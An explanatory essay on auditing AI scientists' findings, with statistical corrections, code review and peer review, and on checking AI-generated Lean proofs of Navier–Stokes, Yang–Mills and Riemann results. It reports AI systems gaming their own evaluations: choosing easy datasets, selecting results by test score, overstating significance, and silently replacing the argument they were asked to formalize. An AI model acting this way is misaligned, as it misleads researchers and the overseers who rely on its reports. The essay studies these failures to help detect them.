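The intervals come from Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions, and are probably too narrow. The formula treats the statements as independent, but they came from only three reports, and one early mistake can spoil several statements in the same report. Even if the statements were independent, estimating the accuracy of the interpretations to within 10 percentage points would take about 95 of them, five times as many as the experts judged.

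Interpretations matter most because a discovery is usually an interpretation. For example, data analysis showed that certain molecules became more plentiful in a cooled brain, and the interpretation was that the cells were recycling nucleotides to save energy. Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos did badly on interpretations because it tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. Their evaluators also noticed that it makes claims that are too strong.

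Errors also accumulate when a conclusion depends on several statements. If it depends on five, each with a 79.4% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, all five are right only 32% of the time (0.794⁵). Four data-analysis statements and one interpretation give almost the same result, 31%. The probability is higher if errors cluster, and reaches 79% if the five statements are always right or wrong together. Kosmos's reports typically contain three or four narratives of about 25 claims each, so a reader should expect about five wrong claims in each narrative.

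The marking was lenient on badly worded or incomplete statements. If an expert first answered "unsure" for that reason, the researchers clarified the statement or supplied more information and asked again, so the 79.4% covers some statements in a better form than the one in the report. The marking may have been harsh on other statements, because an expert whose own analysis gave a different result would mark the statement as refuted even if both analyses were reasonable.

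Hiding the code also had a drawback. An expert who checks only the statement will give Kosmos credit if it is true, even if the code behind it was wrong. This is a problem if the developer wants to predict how the same code will do on the next dataset, but not if the developer only wants to know whether this statement is true. A second group of experts could check the code behind the same statements.

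### How many analyses came first?

As the first section showed, 20 independent tests on data with no effect have a 64% chance of giving at least one p-value below 0.05. The smallest of the 20 p-values has an even chance of being below 0.034. An average Kosmos run includes 166 sessions by its data-analysis agent. If each session ran one independent test and there was nothing to find, about eight tests would be significant, and the chance of at least one would be 99.98%.

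The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 20 tests the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.0025, and for 166 tests to 0.0003. This is stricter than necessary when the tests overlap, as tests on one dataset usually do. An auditor can instead shuffle the outcome, run all 166 analyses on the shuffled data and record the best result. Doing this 999 times shows how often a search of this size finds something as good as the original result by chance.

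Rerunning the same analyses on shuffled data works if the list of analyses was fixed in advance. But an AI scientist usually decides what to try next after seeing the last result, so it would have made different decisions on shuffled data. The auditor then has to repeat the whole run, which can take twelve hours with Kosmos. Twenty repeats would be enough to expose a search that nearly always finds something, even in shuffled data, but not enough to confirm a very small p-value.

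The count also has to include what people did. In its study of Alzheimer's disease, Kosmos ran for 35 cycles and produced reports after the 8th and the 35th. The researchers found the earlier report more coherent, wrote new titles and summaries based on it, and had the final report generated from these and the work of all 35 cycles. For the study of solar cells, the instructions included a warning that "Kosmos previously miscalculated fill factors", a measure of a cell's performance, and a list of which values to trust, so someone must have seen an earlier run go wrong. Both interventions were sensible, but a reader who doesn't know about them will think that the system reached its results by itself at the first attempt.

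### Null models for three claims

In *When AI Does Science*, Humza Nusrat and Omar Nusrat audited three claims that Kosmos made about radiation biology. For each claim, they recomputed the result from public data, then repeated the calculation thousands of times with randomly chosen genes.

The first claim was about p53, a protein that switches on other genes when radiation damages a cell's DNA. Kosmos proposed that the strength of this reaction depends on how active five DNA-damage genes are before the radiation. Only four cell lines in the dataset had complete measurements, and the rank correlation across them was −0.40. Of 10,000 random sets of five genes, 75.6% gave a correlation at least as strong, and the Nusrats called the claim refuted.

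Nearly the same figure can be calculated without any gene data. Four cell lines can be ranked in 24 orders, and 18 of these (75%) give a rank correlation of at least 0.4 in either direction. Even a perfect correlation in either direction would occur by chance in 2 of the 24 orders, or 8% of the time. Four cell lines could therefore never have supported the claim at the usual 5% level, and they cannot refute it either, so "unsupported" would be a fairer verdict.

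The second claim named two genes whose activity before irradiation supposedly predicts how breast cancer cells respond. In 16 cell lines, Kosmos linked OGT to a group of genes that radiation turns down, and CDO1 to a group it turns up. OGT's correlation was 0.23, and 34% of random genes correlated at least as well, so the Nusrats rejected that half of the claim. CDO1's correlation was 0.70, and only 0.39% of random genes correlated at least as well. The Nusrats consider the CDO1 link a well-supported discovery.

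The strength of the CDO1 result depends on how Kosmos found the gene. If Kosmos picked CDO1 from the literature and then tested it, a random gene is a fair comparison. If it scanned all of the roughly 20,000 human genes for the best predictor, about 80 of them would do at least as well as CDO1, and CDO1 should be compared with the best gene from a scan of shuffled data. An auditor would have to read Kosmos's code and logs to find out which it did.

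The third claim was that the average activity of 12 genes, used as a score, predicts how soon prostate cancer returns after radiotherapy and hormone treatment. The Nusrats tested this on data from 248 patients. In 61.3% of comparable pairs, the patient with the higher score relapsed first (a concordance index of 0.613), compared with 50% for guessing. Only 1.7% of 5,000 random 12-gene signatures did as well. The rate of recurrence was also 2.46 times as high for each extra unit of the score (the hazard ratio). The usual test gave this a p-value of 0.007, but 37% of the random signatures had an effect at least as large. The Nusrats called the result ambiguous.

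A conventional test compares the signature with having no information at all, which is too easy to beat here. Many genes become more active when tumour cells divide quickly, so a dozen genes picked at random will often help predict a patient's prospects. Venet, Dumont and Detours showed in 2011 that most random signatures are associated with the outcome of breast cancer. A null model made of random genes is therefore a more appropriate comparison.

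The hazard ratio is an awkward measure for this purpose because it depends on how widely a signature's score varies between patients. The concordance index doesn't have this problem, and by that measure the signature looks a little better than the verdict suggests. But the Nusrats made five comparisons, so by Bonferroni's rule each would need a p-value below 0.01. CDO1 meets that threshold, with a p-value of 0.0039, but the signature doesn't, at 0.0166.

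They used the same datasets as Kosmos, so their null models can show that a pattern is unusual in those data, but not that it will appear in other patients or cells. They also point out that drawing genes at random treats them as interchangeable, although the expression of genes in the same pathway tends to rise and fall together.

### Four ways to go wrong

An auditor finds more when looking for specific mistakes. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah tested two AI scientists, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2, for four mistakes common in machine learning. A machine learning program learns from training data, and researchers then measure its accuracy on test data that should stay untouched until the end. For their tests, Luo and colleagues invented a puzzle that no system could have encountered before, in which a hidden rule accepts or rejects strings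 of coloured shapes.

- **Choosing easy datasets.** Each system had to pick four of 20 datasets, which had meaningless names and varied in difficulty. When The AI Scientist-v2 saw only the names, 18% of its choices came from the easiest group. When it also saw the best previous score on each dataset, this rose to 47%. Agent Laboratory mostly ignored difficulty and took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice.
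- **Using the test data for training.** This was the added-noise test described at the beginning, in which 20% or 30% of the examples had the wrong label. Neither system peeked at the test data.
- **Choosing a flattering measure.** The systems could report two equally valid measures of accuracy, one of which the researchers had pulled down with wrong labels. Neither system favoured the better-looking one. But Agent Laboratory reported only the first measure in all 20 runs in which the instructions listed a particular one first, whichever looked better.
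- **Choosing a result for its test score.** The researchers took five results from each of 20 projects, ranked from best to worst, and then reversed only their test scores. The AI Scientist-v2 had never chosen the result with the worst training performance, but it did so in 49% of trials once that result had the best test score. For Agent Laboratory the share rose from 1% to 10%.

The last mistake, picking the best of several test scores, is the hardest to see from outside because every number in the report can be correct. If five methods are all truly 70% accurate and each is tested on its own set of 1,000 examples, the best score will be about 71.7% on average, purely by luck. With a hundred such methods, it will be about 73.6%. In a field where papers compete over one or two percentage points, gains of this size can be mistaken for real improvements.

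Luo and colleagues then tested whether an auditor could catch these mistakes. For each one, they assembled 200 projects, half of them flawed, and had the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash judge them. With only the finished paper, the model was right 51% of the time, about the same as chance. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time, catching 78% of the flawed projects and wrongly flagging 30% of the sound ones. Sound projects were therefore only about 1.05 times as likely as flawed ones to pass an audit of the paper alone, so passing is practically worthless as evidence that a project is sound. With logs and code, this likelihood ratio rises to 3.2.

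Newer models would probably do better than 74%. They could not do much better with the paper alone, because it usually omits the discarded results. Luo and colleagues want journals to require the logs and code for any research that an AI scientist produced.

### What reading the code turns up

People who read only the paper have the same difficulty. *CodeScientist* (Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI scientist that ran 250 experiments on language-model agents in simulated environments, making five attempts at each of 50 ideas. It put forward 19 discoveries. Three outside researchers read its papers, and a majority judged 13 of the 19 discoveries sound enough and at least slightly new.

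One of the paper's authors then read the code and logs for these 13 discoveries, repeated the experiments with more samples, and rejected 7. Three effects disappeared in the larger samples. In a fourth case, the system had reported that an agent did better if it checked its map of the surroundings before using it. The code showed that both this agent and the one it was compared with chose their actions at random and never used the map. The other three rejected discoveries had problems such as a comparison that was too easy to beat.

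Jansen and colleagues warn that such errors can hide in one or a few lines of a long program that mostly does what the report describes. The programs here averaged 506 lines. The only reviewer was an author who knew which system had written the code, but an author has more reason to be lenient than harsh, which makes the seven rejections more believable.

Selection may explain the effects that disappeared. The system put an idea forward if at least one of its five attempts gave an interesting result. If each attempt had a 5% chance of giving one by chance, then 23% of ideas with no real effect would have passed, or 11 out of 50.

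### Why re-running may not settle a claim

Rerunning the code can confirm only that it produces the numbers in the report. To find out whether another reasonable analysis would produce them too, somebody has to analyse the data afresh, and two careful people can get quite different answers from the same data.

Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, had AI agents try to reproduce a 2022 paper by Rix and colleagues about old stars near the centre of the Milky Way. The 2022 paper reported that these stars spread about 2.7 kiloparsecs from the centre (a kiloparsec is roughly 3,260 light years). In every run, the agents confirmed that the stars are concentrated towards the centre, but they could not reproduce the 2.7 kiloparsec figure. When they followed the stated method, they got nearly 30,000 stars, whereas the 2022 paper had used 18,000 to 20,000.

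Wang and colleagues then listed the choices that the paper had left open. An analyst could define the sample in three ways, include or exclude the part of the sky near the plane of the galaxy, and correct or ignore a small bias in the measured distances. This made 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 analyses, and the researchers fixed the list before running any of them. All 12 ran without errors and gave results from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, including one of about 2.70.

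The distance correction shows how much a detail can matter. Astronomers calculate a star's distance from its parallax, the yearly shift in its apparent position. The distance in kiloparsecs is 1 divided by the parallax in thousandths of an arcsecond, so a parallax of 0.125 puts a star 8 kiloparsecs away. Adding the correction of 0.02 to the parallax reduces that distance to 6.9 kiloparsecs. The agents had read about this correction in Rix and colleagues' paper, but did not realise that it mattered for the later calculation until they saw the 12 results side by side.

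The analysis that gave 2.70 may not be the one Rix and colleagues used. Twelve results spread evenly from 2.16 to 3.53 would be about 0.12 apart, so one of them would fall within about 0.06 of any number in that range. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that matching a published result does not show that an agent has reconstructed the reasoning behind it.

The 12 analyses also differ in quality. Six leave out a correction for a known fault in the instrument, and a specialist might well rule those out, though Wang and colleagues treat all 12 as plausible. An auditor should ask specialists to strike out the indefensible analyses before anyone sees the results, and then report the range of results from the rest. Sometimes the range will support only a weaker claim. The old stars crowded towards the centre in every run, but the figure of 2.7 kiloparsecs depends on choices that the reader has to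 take on trust.

Papers often omit details needed to reproduce their results. Wang and colleagues examined 13 astronomy papers from *Nature* and found that 11 left out at least one choice needed to get from the public data to the published number. A reproduction may therefore fail because the paper's description is incomplete. An AI scientist has an advantage here over a human author because its code records every choice. An auditor can change these choices one at a time to see which ones the claim depends on, but only if the record is published. Wang and colleagues' preprint leaves blank the names of the AI models and the number of runs.

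### Experts and peer reviewers

In 2025, Sakana AI submitted papers written by The AI Scientist-v2 to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers knew that a machine had written some of the submissions but not which ones. One of Sakana's papers scored 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, which was above the average acceptance threshold and higher than 55% of the papers by people. Sakana then withdrew it, as planned. According to the Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026), the team submitted three papers, and the other two fell below the threshold. People had also picked out the system's most promising work at each major stage.

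Acceptance is weak evidence that a paper's claims are true. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) explains that NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, doesn't expect its reviewers to verify every line. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. They disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. In the CodeScientist study, only 6 of the 13 discoveries that satisfied the outside reviewers held up when the code was checked.

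Developers can also submit many papers and mention only the accepted ones. Sakana and its partners disclosed all three of their submissions, but developers don't have to do this.

Kirgis and colleagues tried a more demanding review. They took the research questions of two teams with unpublished papers under submission to NeurIPS 2026 and gave each question to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 for the language model and additional computing for experiments, and did all the programming unaided. The teams, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' papers as they would grade a conference submission. One paper got 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result.

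The authors complained that the data and experiments seemed arbitrarily chosen and that the conclusions did not follow from the evidence. Both agents had tested their ideas on small datasets that they had invented or put together by hand, and presented the failure to find an effect as a substantive result. A study that is too small will usually miss an effect that exists, so finding nothing is only weak evidence that there is no effect. Someone who had never worked on the question might not have known how much data it needed.

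These reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems but consider the papers so poor that bias can hardly explain the verdicts. The study also covered only two questions, both about AI research. It would be fairer to hire a second team of people to work on the same question and have the original authors grade both papers without knowing who wrote which, but this would take months of the second team's time.

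Differences in selection and review help explain the two outcomes. Sakana's paper was the best of three, and it was reviewed by people new to its question for a workshop, where standards are lower than at the main conference. The work of Kirgis's agents was judged by the people who knew the most about their question. Such expert reviewers are much more useful for an audit, but even a rejection doesn't show that a paper's claims are false, because a reviewer may reject a true claim for being dull or having thin evidence.

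### What AI judges add

An AI judge can read all 42,000 lines of code from an average Kosmos run, which no volunteer reviewer will do, and it can do so again after every revision. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and the reviewers raised many of the objections that the original authors later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments, but a developer reading the same reviews could have stopped the project days earlier.

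The agents' own AI reviews never recommended acceptance. They were right both times, but a reviewer that rejects everything would also have been right. A test of whether a reviewer can tell good work from bad therefore has to include some good work.

Sakana and its partners tested their Automated Reviewer, which combines five separate reviews by a language model into a decision, by comparing its decisions with those ICLR had made on real papers. It reached a balanced accuracy of 69%, the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected papers. The Vector Institute compares this with 66% agreement between human reviewers. But the Automated Reviewer predicts what people will decide, so it can at best be as good a guide to the truth as they are. An AI scientist that uses such a reviewer to choose between its drafts will learn to write papers that reviewers would accept, whether or not the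 findings are correct.

AI judges are least useful where they make the same mistakes as the system they are judging. To check two of Kosmos's claims about Alzheimer's disease and ageing neurons, Mitchener and colleagues had Kosmos's own data-analysis agent test each claim five times on the same data. All ten runs supported the claims. This shows that the agent is consistent, but if it had misunderstood how the data were normalised, it would probably have done so in every run. The researchers also gave it three other datasets, on which 14 of 15 runs agreed with the original claims. That is better evidence because the data were different, but the same agent still did the analysis.

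An auditor can measure how far two judges share their mistakes. If they err at rates *e*₁ and *e*₂, and do so independently, they will disagree on a share of claims equal to

*e*₁(1 − *e*₂) + *e*₂(1 − *e*₁)

If two judges are each wrong on 20% of claims and their errors are independent, they should disagree on 32% of claims and both be wrong on 4%. If they disagree on only 10%, both are wrong on 15%. The second judge then repeats three quarters of the first judge's mistakes, so adding it achieves very little.

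Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026), in *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, applied this formula to people. Ten experts chose the crystal with the more promising electronic structure in each of the same 200 pairs, and the researchers compared their choices with a numerical score. For 44 of the 45 possible pairs of experts, the two disagreed with each other less than they would have if each had departed from the score at random. The researchers concluded that the experts shared a criterion that the score left out.

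Among AI judges, the same pattern could come from a shared insight or a shared blind spot, and the formula cannot distinguish them. The auditor therefore needs to test the judges on claims already known to be true or false. The auditor can create false ones by planting errors in sound analyses, for example by swapping two columns of data or testing a model on the examples it learned from, and then count how many errors each judge finds. Using models from different companies may help, but these models have learned from much of the same text, so the auditor should measure how much their mistakes overlap rather than assume the overlap is small. Twenty planted errors are enough for a rough estimate. A judge that finds 17 of them probably misses between 5% and 36% of errors of that kind.

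## Checking a proof that nobody has fully understood

An AI judge may overlook the same errors as the system it is judging. In mathematics, a formal proof can be checked without relying on anyone's opinion of the argument, because it is written in a language, such as Lean, in which a program can check every step. In November 2026, several such programs accepted a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis that was about 17 million lines long. No mathematician fully understood it, including the one who had produced it with Claude.

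These programs establish only that the proof leads to the theorem in the file. People still have to check whether that theorem matches the original mathematical question.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean began at Microsoft in the early 2010s as a tool for verifying software. A non-profit, the Lean Focused Research Organization, now develops it. Its users have built Mathlib, a library of definitions and theorems that most Lean proofs depend on.

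A theorem in Lean has a statement and a proof. The statement uses terms such as "prime number", whose definitions rest on simpler definitions. The proof may cite earlier theorems, and this chain of citations ends in axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs three axioms. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second allows related objects to be merged into one, as when 1/2 and 2/4 become the same fraction. The third is the axiom of choice, which allows an element to be picked from any collection that isn't empty.

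Lean treats every statement as a type. In most programming languages, a type describes a kind of value, such as "natural number" for 7. In Lean, "2 + 2 = 4" is also a type, and any object of that type is a proof that 2 + 2 = 4. A proof that A implies B is a function that turns a proof of A into a proof of B. If *f* is such a function and *h* is a proof of A, then *f* applied to *h* is a proof of B. To check this step, Lean looks up what *f* requires, confirms that *h* is a proof of A, and gives the result the type B. If *h* proved anything else, Lean would reject the step. A long proof consists of millions of such steps.

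A small part of Lean called the kernel does this checking. Other parts of Lean, which help authors find steps, may contain bugs, and an AI model that writes the whole proof may make mistakes. Neither makes the check less reliable, because the kernel checks the finished steps in the same way wherever they came from. Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describes the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs.

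### Correct theorems that miss their point

Lean's natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on. Subtracting one from another has to give a natural number, so Lean gives 0 whenever the answer would be negative. In Lean's natural numbers, 2 − 3 = 0. Suppose someone wants to prove that no company ever makes a loss, and writes:

```
theorem no_loss (income costs : ℕ) : 0 ≤ income - costs :=
  Nat.zero_le (income - costs)
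```

The first line is the statement. The second is the proof, which uses the library's theorem that no natural number is below 0. Lean accepts the proof. A company with an income of 2 and costs of 3 has lost 1, but in this theorem its profit is 0. If the author replaced ℕ (the natural numbers) with ℤ (the integers, which include negative numbers), the statement would be false and no proof of it would pass.

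A theorem can also be true but empty because nothing satisfies its conditions. For example, every even prime greater than 2 is divisible by 7, because there are no such primes. In a research paper, the contradiction may be spread over several definitions that each look correct. A reader can test for this by asking for an example and a Lean proof that it meets all the conditions.

An author can hide the conclusion in a definition. If the author defines a "good function" as one whose zeros all lie on a certain line, then a theorem that the zeros of good functions lie on that line assumes its own conclusion. Lean won't list this assumption among the axioms, because it is a condition of the theorem.

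### The order of the checks

1. Read the formal statement and every definition it uses, including those from Mathlib. Test unfamiliar definitions on cases with known answers.
2. Ask Lean to list the axioms behind the theorem. Any axiom beyond the three standard ones needs an explanation.
3. Look for unproved gaps. Authors mark an unfinished step with the word "sorry", and Lean lets the rest of the file compile with a warning. Compile the whole project on a clean machine, with the versions of Lean and Mathlib that its authors used.
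4. Export the proof to a file that contains no runnable code, and give it to checkers that different people wrote in different programming languages.
5. Compare the formal proof with the written paper, lemma by lemma.

Developers with no training in mathematics can do the second, third and fourth steps. The first step needs a specialist, though perhaps only for a few pages. The fifth can take months, but people who intend to use only the final theorem can skip it.

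The export is a precaution against sabotage. *Verifying leangoppa* (2023) warns that Lean is a general-purpose programming language, and malicious code in the files could spoil the verification or delete data. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that several checkers are better than one because Lean has had bugs, and a bug in one checker is unlikely to be in another written by someone else in a different language.

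A tool called comparator helps with the first three steps. The person checking the proof writes the theorem in a separate file, and the tool checks that the submitted project proves exactly that theorem using only permitted axioms. Anthropic used it in August 2026 for an earlier result by Claude about the zeros of the zeta function, which two of the company's mathematicians had also examined.

After these checks, nearly all of the remaining risk is that the formal statement does not match the original question. If the checkers wrongly accept one proof in 100,000, and one formal statement in 50 fails to match, the total risk is about 2%. Adding another checker would hardly change that, but having a second specialist read the statement might well lower it.

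### Navier–Stokes: the external force

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth a million dollars, is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI told reporters that an unreleased model had proved that it can. Stan (2026) reported that evening, in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, that the company had not yet published the proof. OpenAI then released a 166-page paper and a Lean version. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, about 10,000 AI agents had worked on the proof for 88 hours, and the Lean version had taken another 17 hours.

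The theorem concerns a fluid that starts at rest. For any viscosity (the fluid's internal friction), there is a smooth external force, confined to a limited region, that drives the fluid until its speed becomes infinite at one point. The model worked backwards, first designing a flow that blows up in this way and then using the equations to calculate the force needed to produce it. Anyone can calculate such a force for any flow, but when the flow blows up, the force usually does too. The hard part is keeping the force smooth while the speed goes to infinity.

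The official Navier-Stokes problem has four versions, and version C allows an external force. But in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Howlett (2026) reports that most experts had wanted a blowup without any force. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told him that the prize problem is settled but the main problem is not.

Ten days after the announcement, Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026) showed in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* that the force cannot simply be removed. They study flows that share two features with OpenAI's. The flow's average around an axis obeys certain limits on how fast it can grow, and the flow is perfectly symmetric about that axis in a shrinking core. They suppose the force is analytic, which means its values in any small region determine it everywhere. The flow must then be analytic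 at every moment before the supposed blowup, so its symmetry in the core extends to the whole region. They also prove that a symmetric flow within those limits does not blow up. Since a force of zero is analytic, a flow with both features cannot blow up without a force.

Howlett concludes that OpenAI's method can never solve the problem without a force. This seems right for constructions that keep both features, but the theorem leaves open whether some other flow could blow up. Lean could not have revealed any of this, because a formal proof of version C can be perfectly faithful to it even if, as the objection holds, version C was the less interesting question.

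### Navier–Stokes: two different proofs

OpenAI described its Lean files as formalizations of the results in its paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the files with the paper and found that the two do not contain the same proof.

They showed how this can happen in a small experiment. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true theorem, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is −1 at *x* = 0, where the original expression is 1. The correct factorization is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When asked to translate the argument into Lean, Astra found the correct factorization and produced a valid proof. Lean accepted it, but the written proof was still wrong. A model that has to produce code that compiles has a strong incentive to repair or replace the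 argument it is supposed to translate.

One mismatch between the paper and the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof is in a lemma about functions on a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface. The lemma bounds the first *m* derivatives of one function using the derivatives of another. The bound requires *m* + 4 derivatives of the second function in the paper but *m* + 5 in Lean, so the result confirmed in Lean is weaker than the paper's.

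Readers can check the paper's stronger version by counting powers. The second function is a sum of waves, each labelled by a pair of whole numbers *k*. If *m* + 4 derivatives are bounded, the wave heights shrink at least as fast as 1 ÷ |*k*|^(*m* + 4). The operation in the lemma can enlarge each wave by a factor of about |*k*|, and taking *m* derivatives multiplies it by up to |*k*|^*m*, so the heights still shrink at least as fast as 1 ÷ |*k*|³. The number of waves of a given size |*k*| grows in proportion to |*k*|, so the total behaves like the sum of 1 ÷ |*k*|², which is finite. The paper is therefore right on this point, and the Lean proof uses one more derivative than it needs.

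The other mismatch is harder to assess. To show that two flows are identical, the paper bounds a term involving the difference in their pressures. The Lean proof uses different inequalities, and its bound contains an additional quantity that measures how quickly the difference between the flows varies in space. The paper's bound does not follow from this one.

Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen believes that the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI has said its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Bastounis's team also argues that faithfully translating mathematical text is in general harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. But this result covers all possible texts, and a careful reader can still compare one paper with one set of files.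 AI can help with the comparison. When the team pointed Astra to the two passages, it described the mismatch in just over three minutes.

How much the mismatch matters depends on which part of OpenAI's paper people want to use. *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* (2026) builds on the main theorem, which Lean has checked. Constantin and colleagues needed to know how the flow behaves near the singular point, so they relied on statements inside the paper without verifying them. Their theorem doesn't depend on OpenAI's paper, but its application to OpenAI's flow does.

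Other mathematicians have started to make the proof readable. In *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, Lei and Ren (2026) rewrite the first half of the construction and add a simpler model of the flow's core. They claim no original mathematical contribution. Their version of the first half is already longer than OpenAI's entire paper. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

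### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once, with results on the 372 open problems mentioned earlier. Many came with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that results without one could contain errors, so those need ordinary referees. A single referee who spent a week on each of the 722 manuscripts would need almost 14 years. IT之家 reports that mathematicians expected to need years just to absorb the release, and that some objected to how loosely OpenAI had posted the results, with little explanation.

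A Lean proof shortens this work, but someone still has to read the statement of the theorem. OpenAI claims only partial solutions to many of the problems, so a reader has to compare the formal theorem with the original problem to see how much of the problem the proof settles. A theorem about a special case can pass every checker, and a hurried reader may mistake it for a full solution.

If specialists read 60 randomly chosen formal statements and found them all faithful, they could be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that less than about 5% of all the formal statements are unfaithful.

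### Yang–Mills: five physicists and a million lines

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. To solve the Millennium Prize problem, mathematicians must prove that the theory exists, meaning it is well defined without simplifying approximations, and that it has a mass gap, meaning its lightest particle has a mass above zero.

On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof of Yang–Mills existence, a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, and a disproof of a well-known hypothesis about the speed of algorithms. It released the model's output for the last two, but withheld the 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof and asked five physicists to assess it. According to *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (2026), in Троицкий вариант — Наука, they were Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov, Nikita Nekrasov and the Nobel laureate David Gross. The model had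 finished its written proof on 9 September and the Lean version on 16 October, according to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in the Columbia mathematician Peter Woit's blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026).

On 10 November the five said they were satisfied and released the Lean code, which is about a million lines long. Mint reports that they had checked that the formal version matched the problem. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof. It was sensible for the physicists to read the part that needs knowledge of physics and leave Lean's kernel to check the million lines.

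Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, mentions the de Bruijn factor, which is the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the written one. If a page of the written Yang–Mills proof has 40 lines, the factor is about 22. So even a reader who could follow Lean would do better to start with the written version, provided it contained the same argument.

Woit objects that the theorem isn't the one in the prize problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he points to a passage in the official description that excludes "weak-existence (compactness)" unless other techniques establish properties of the limit. Physicists approximate the theory on a grid of points and then make the grid finer. A compactness argument can show that some sequence of these approximations converges to a limit, but not necessarily that every sequence reaches the same limit or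 that the limit behaves as a quantum theory should. Woit thinks OpenAI has proved only this weak kind of existence.

Jaffe wrote the official description with Edward Witten, and he was one of the five who judged that the proof had settled the existence part. Witten called it a "very important milestone", though he expects it to change little about how physicists work and thinks a proof of the mass gap is still far off. Their opinions are important, but they do not resolve Woit's objection. Specialists can resolve part of it by reading the published Lean statement, which contains exactly the properties of the limit that the proof establishes. They may still disagree about whether those properties meet the requirements of the official description.

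In late November the committee released the written proof, after an advisory group of mathematicians called for its publication. OpenAI had also claimed a proof for a "unified completion of the Standard Model", physicists' theory of the known particles. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit calls that description fraudulent, because the theory in question lacks the Higgs field, which gives particles their mass in the Standard Model. He adds that the committee's assessments of this and a related result are highly incomplete. If he is right about the Higgs field, the announcement's description of the result is badly wrong even if the proof is flawless.

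### The Riemann hypothesis: 17 million lines

The zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + …, which mathematicians extend to complex numbers *s* for which the sum has no value. Knowing where the function is zero helps them estimate how many primes are below a given number. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all these other points have a real part of 1/2.

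On 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced a proof he had developed with Claude over about six weeks. He published a four-page note and 17,374,215 lines of Lean. Reading the Lean at one line per second for eight hours a day would take about 600 days.

The statement, by contrast, is short. In Mathlib, the Riemann hypothesis is that for every complex number *s*, if the zeta function is 0 at *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires a value for every input and so assigns one, which is why the statement excludes 1. A reader also has to check the definition of the zeta function. Mathlib contains proofs that its version equals the usual infinite sum wherever that sum converges, and that it can be differentiated everywhere except at 1. Only one function has both properties, so a mistake in the definition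 is unlikely.

*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described this formal statement more than a year before anyone had a proof, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that two independent comparison tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly this statement.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a record of the checks. The table draws on Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) and ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*.

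| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Compiling all 175,187 files | No errors |
| Axioms behind the five main theorems | Only the three standard ones |
| nanoda, an independent checker | Accepted the proof in about 28 minutes |
| con-leche, another independent checker | Accepted the proof in about 3 minutes |
| lean4lean, a third | Accepted every file, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps |
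| Rebuilding the project on a machine with no network | Produced an identical export of 61.5 billion bytes |

Sutherland also used the theorem to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. This is a good test of faithfulness, because a distorted version would probably not yield them. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

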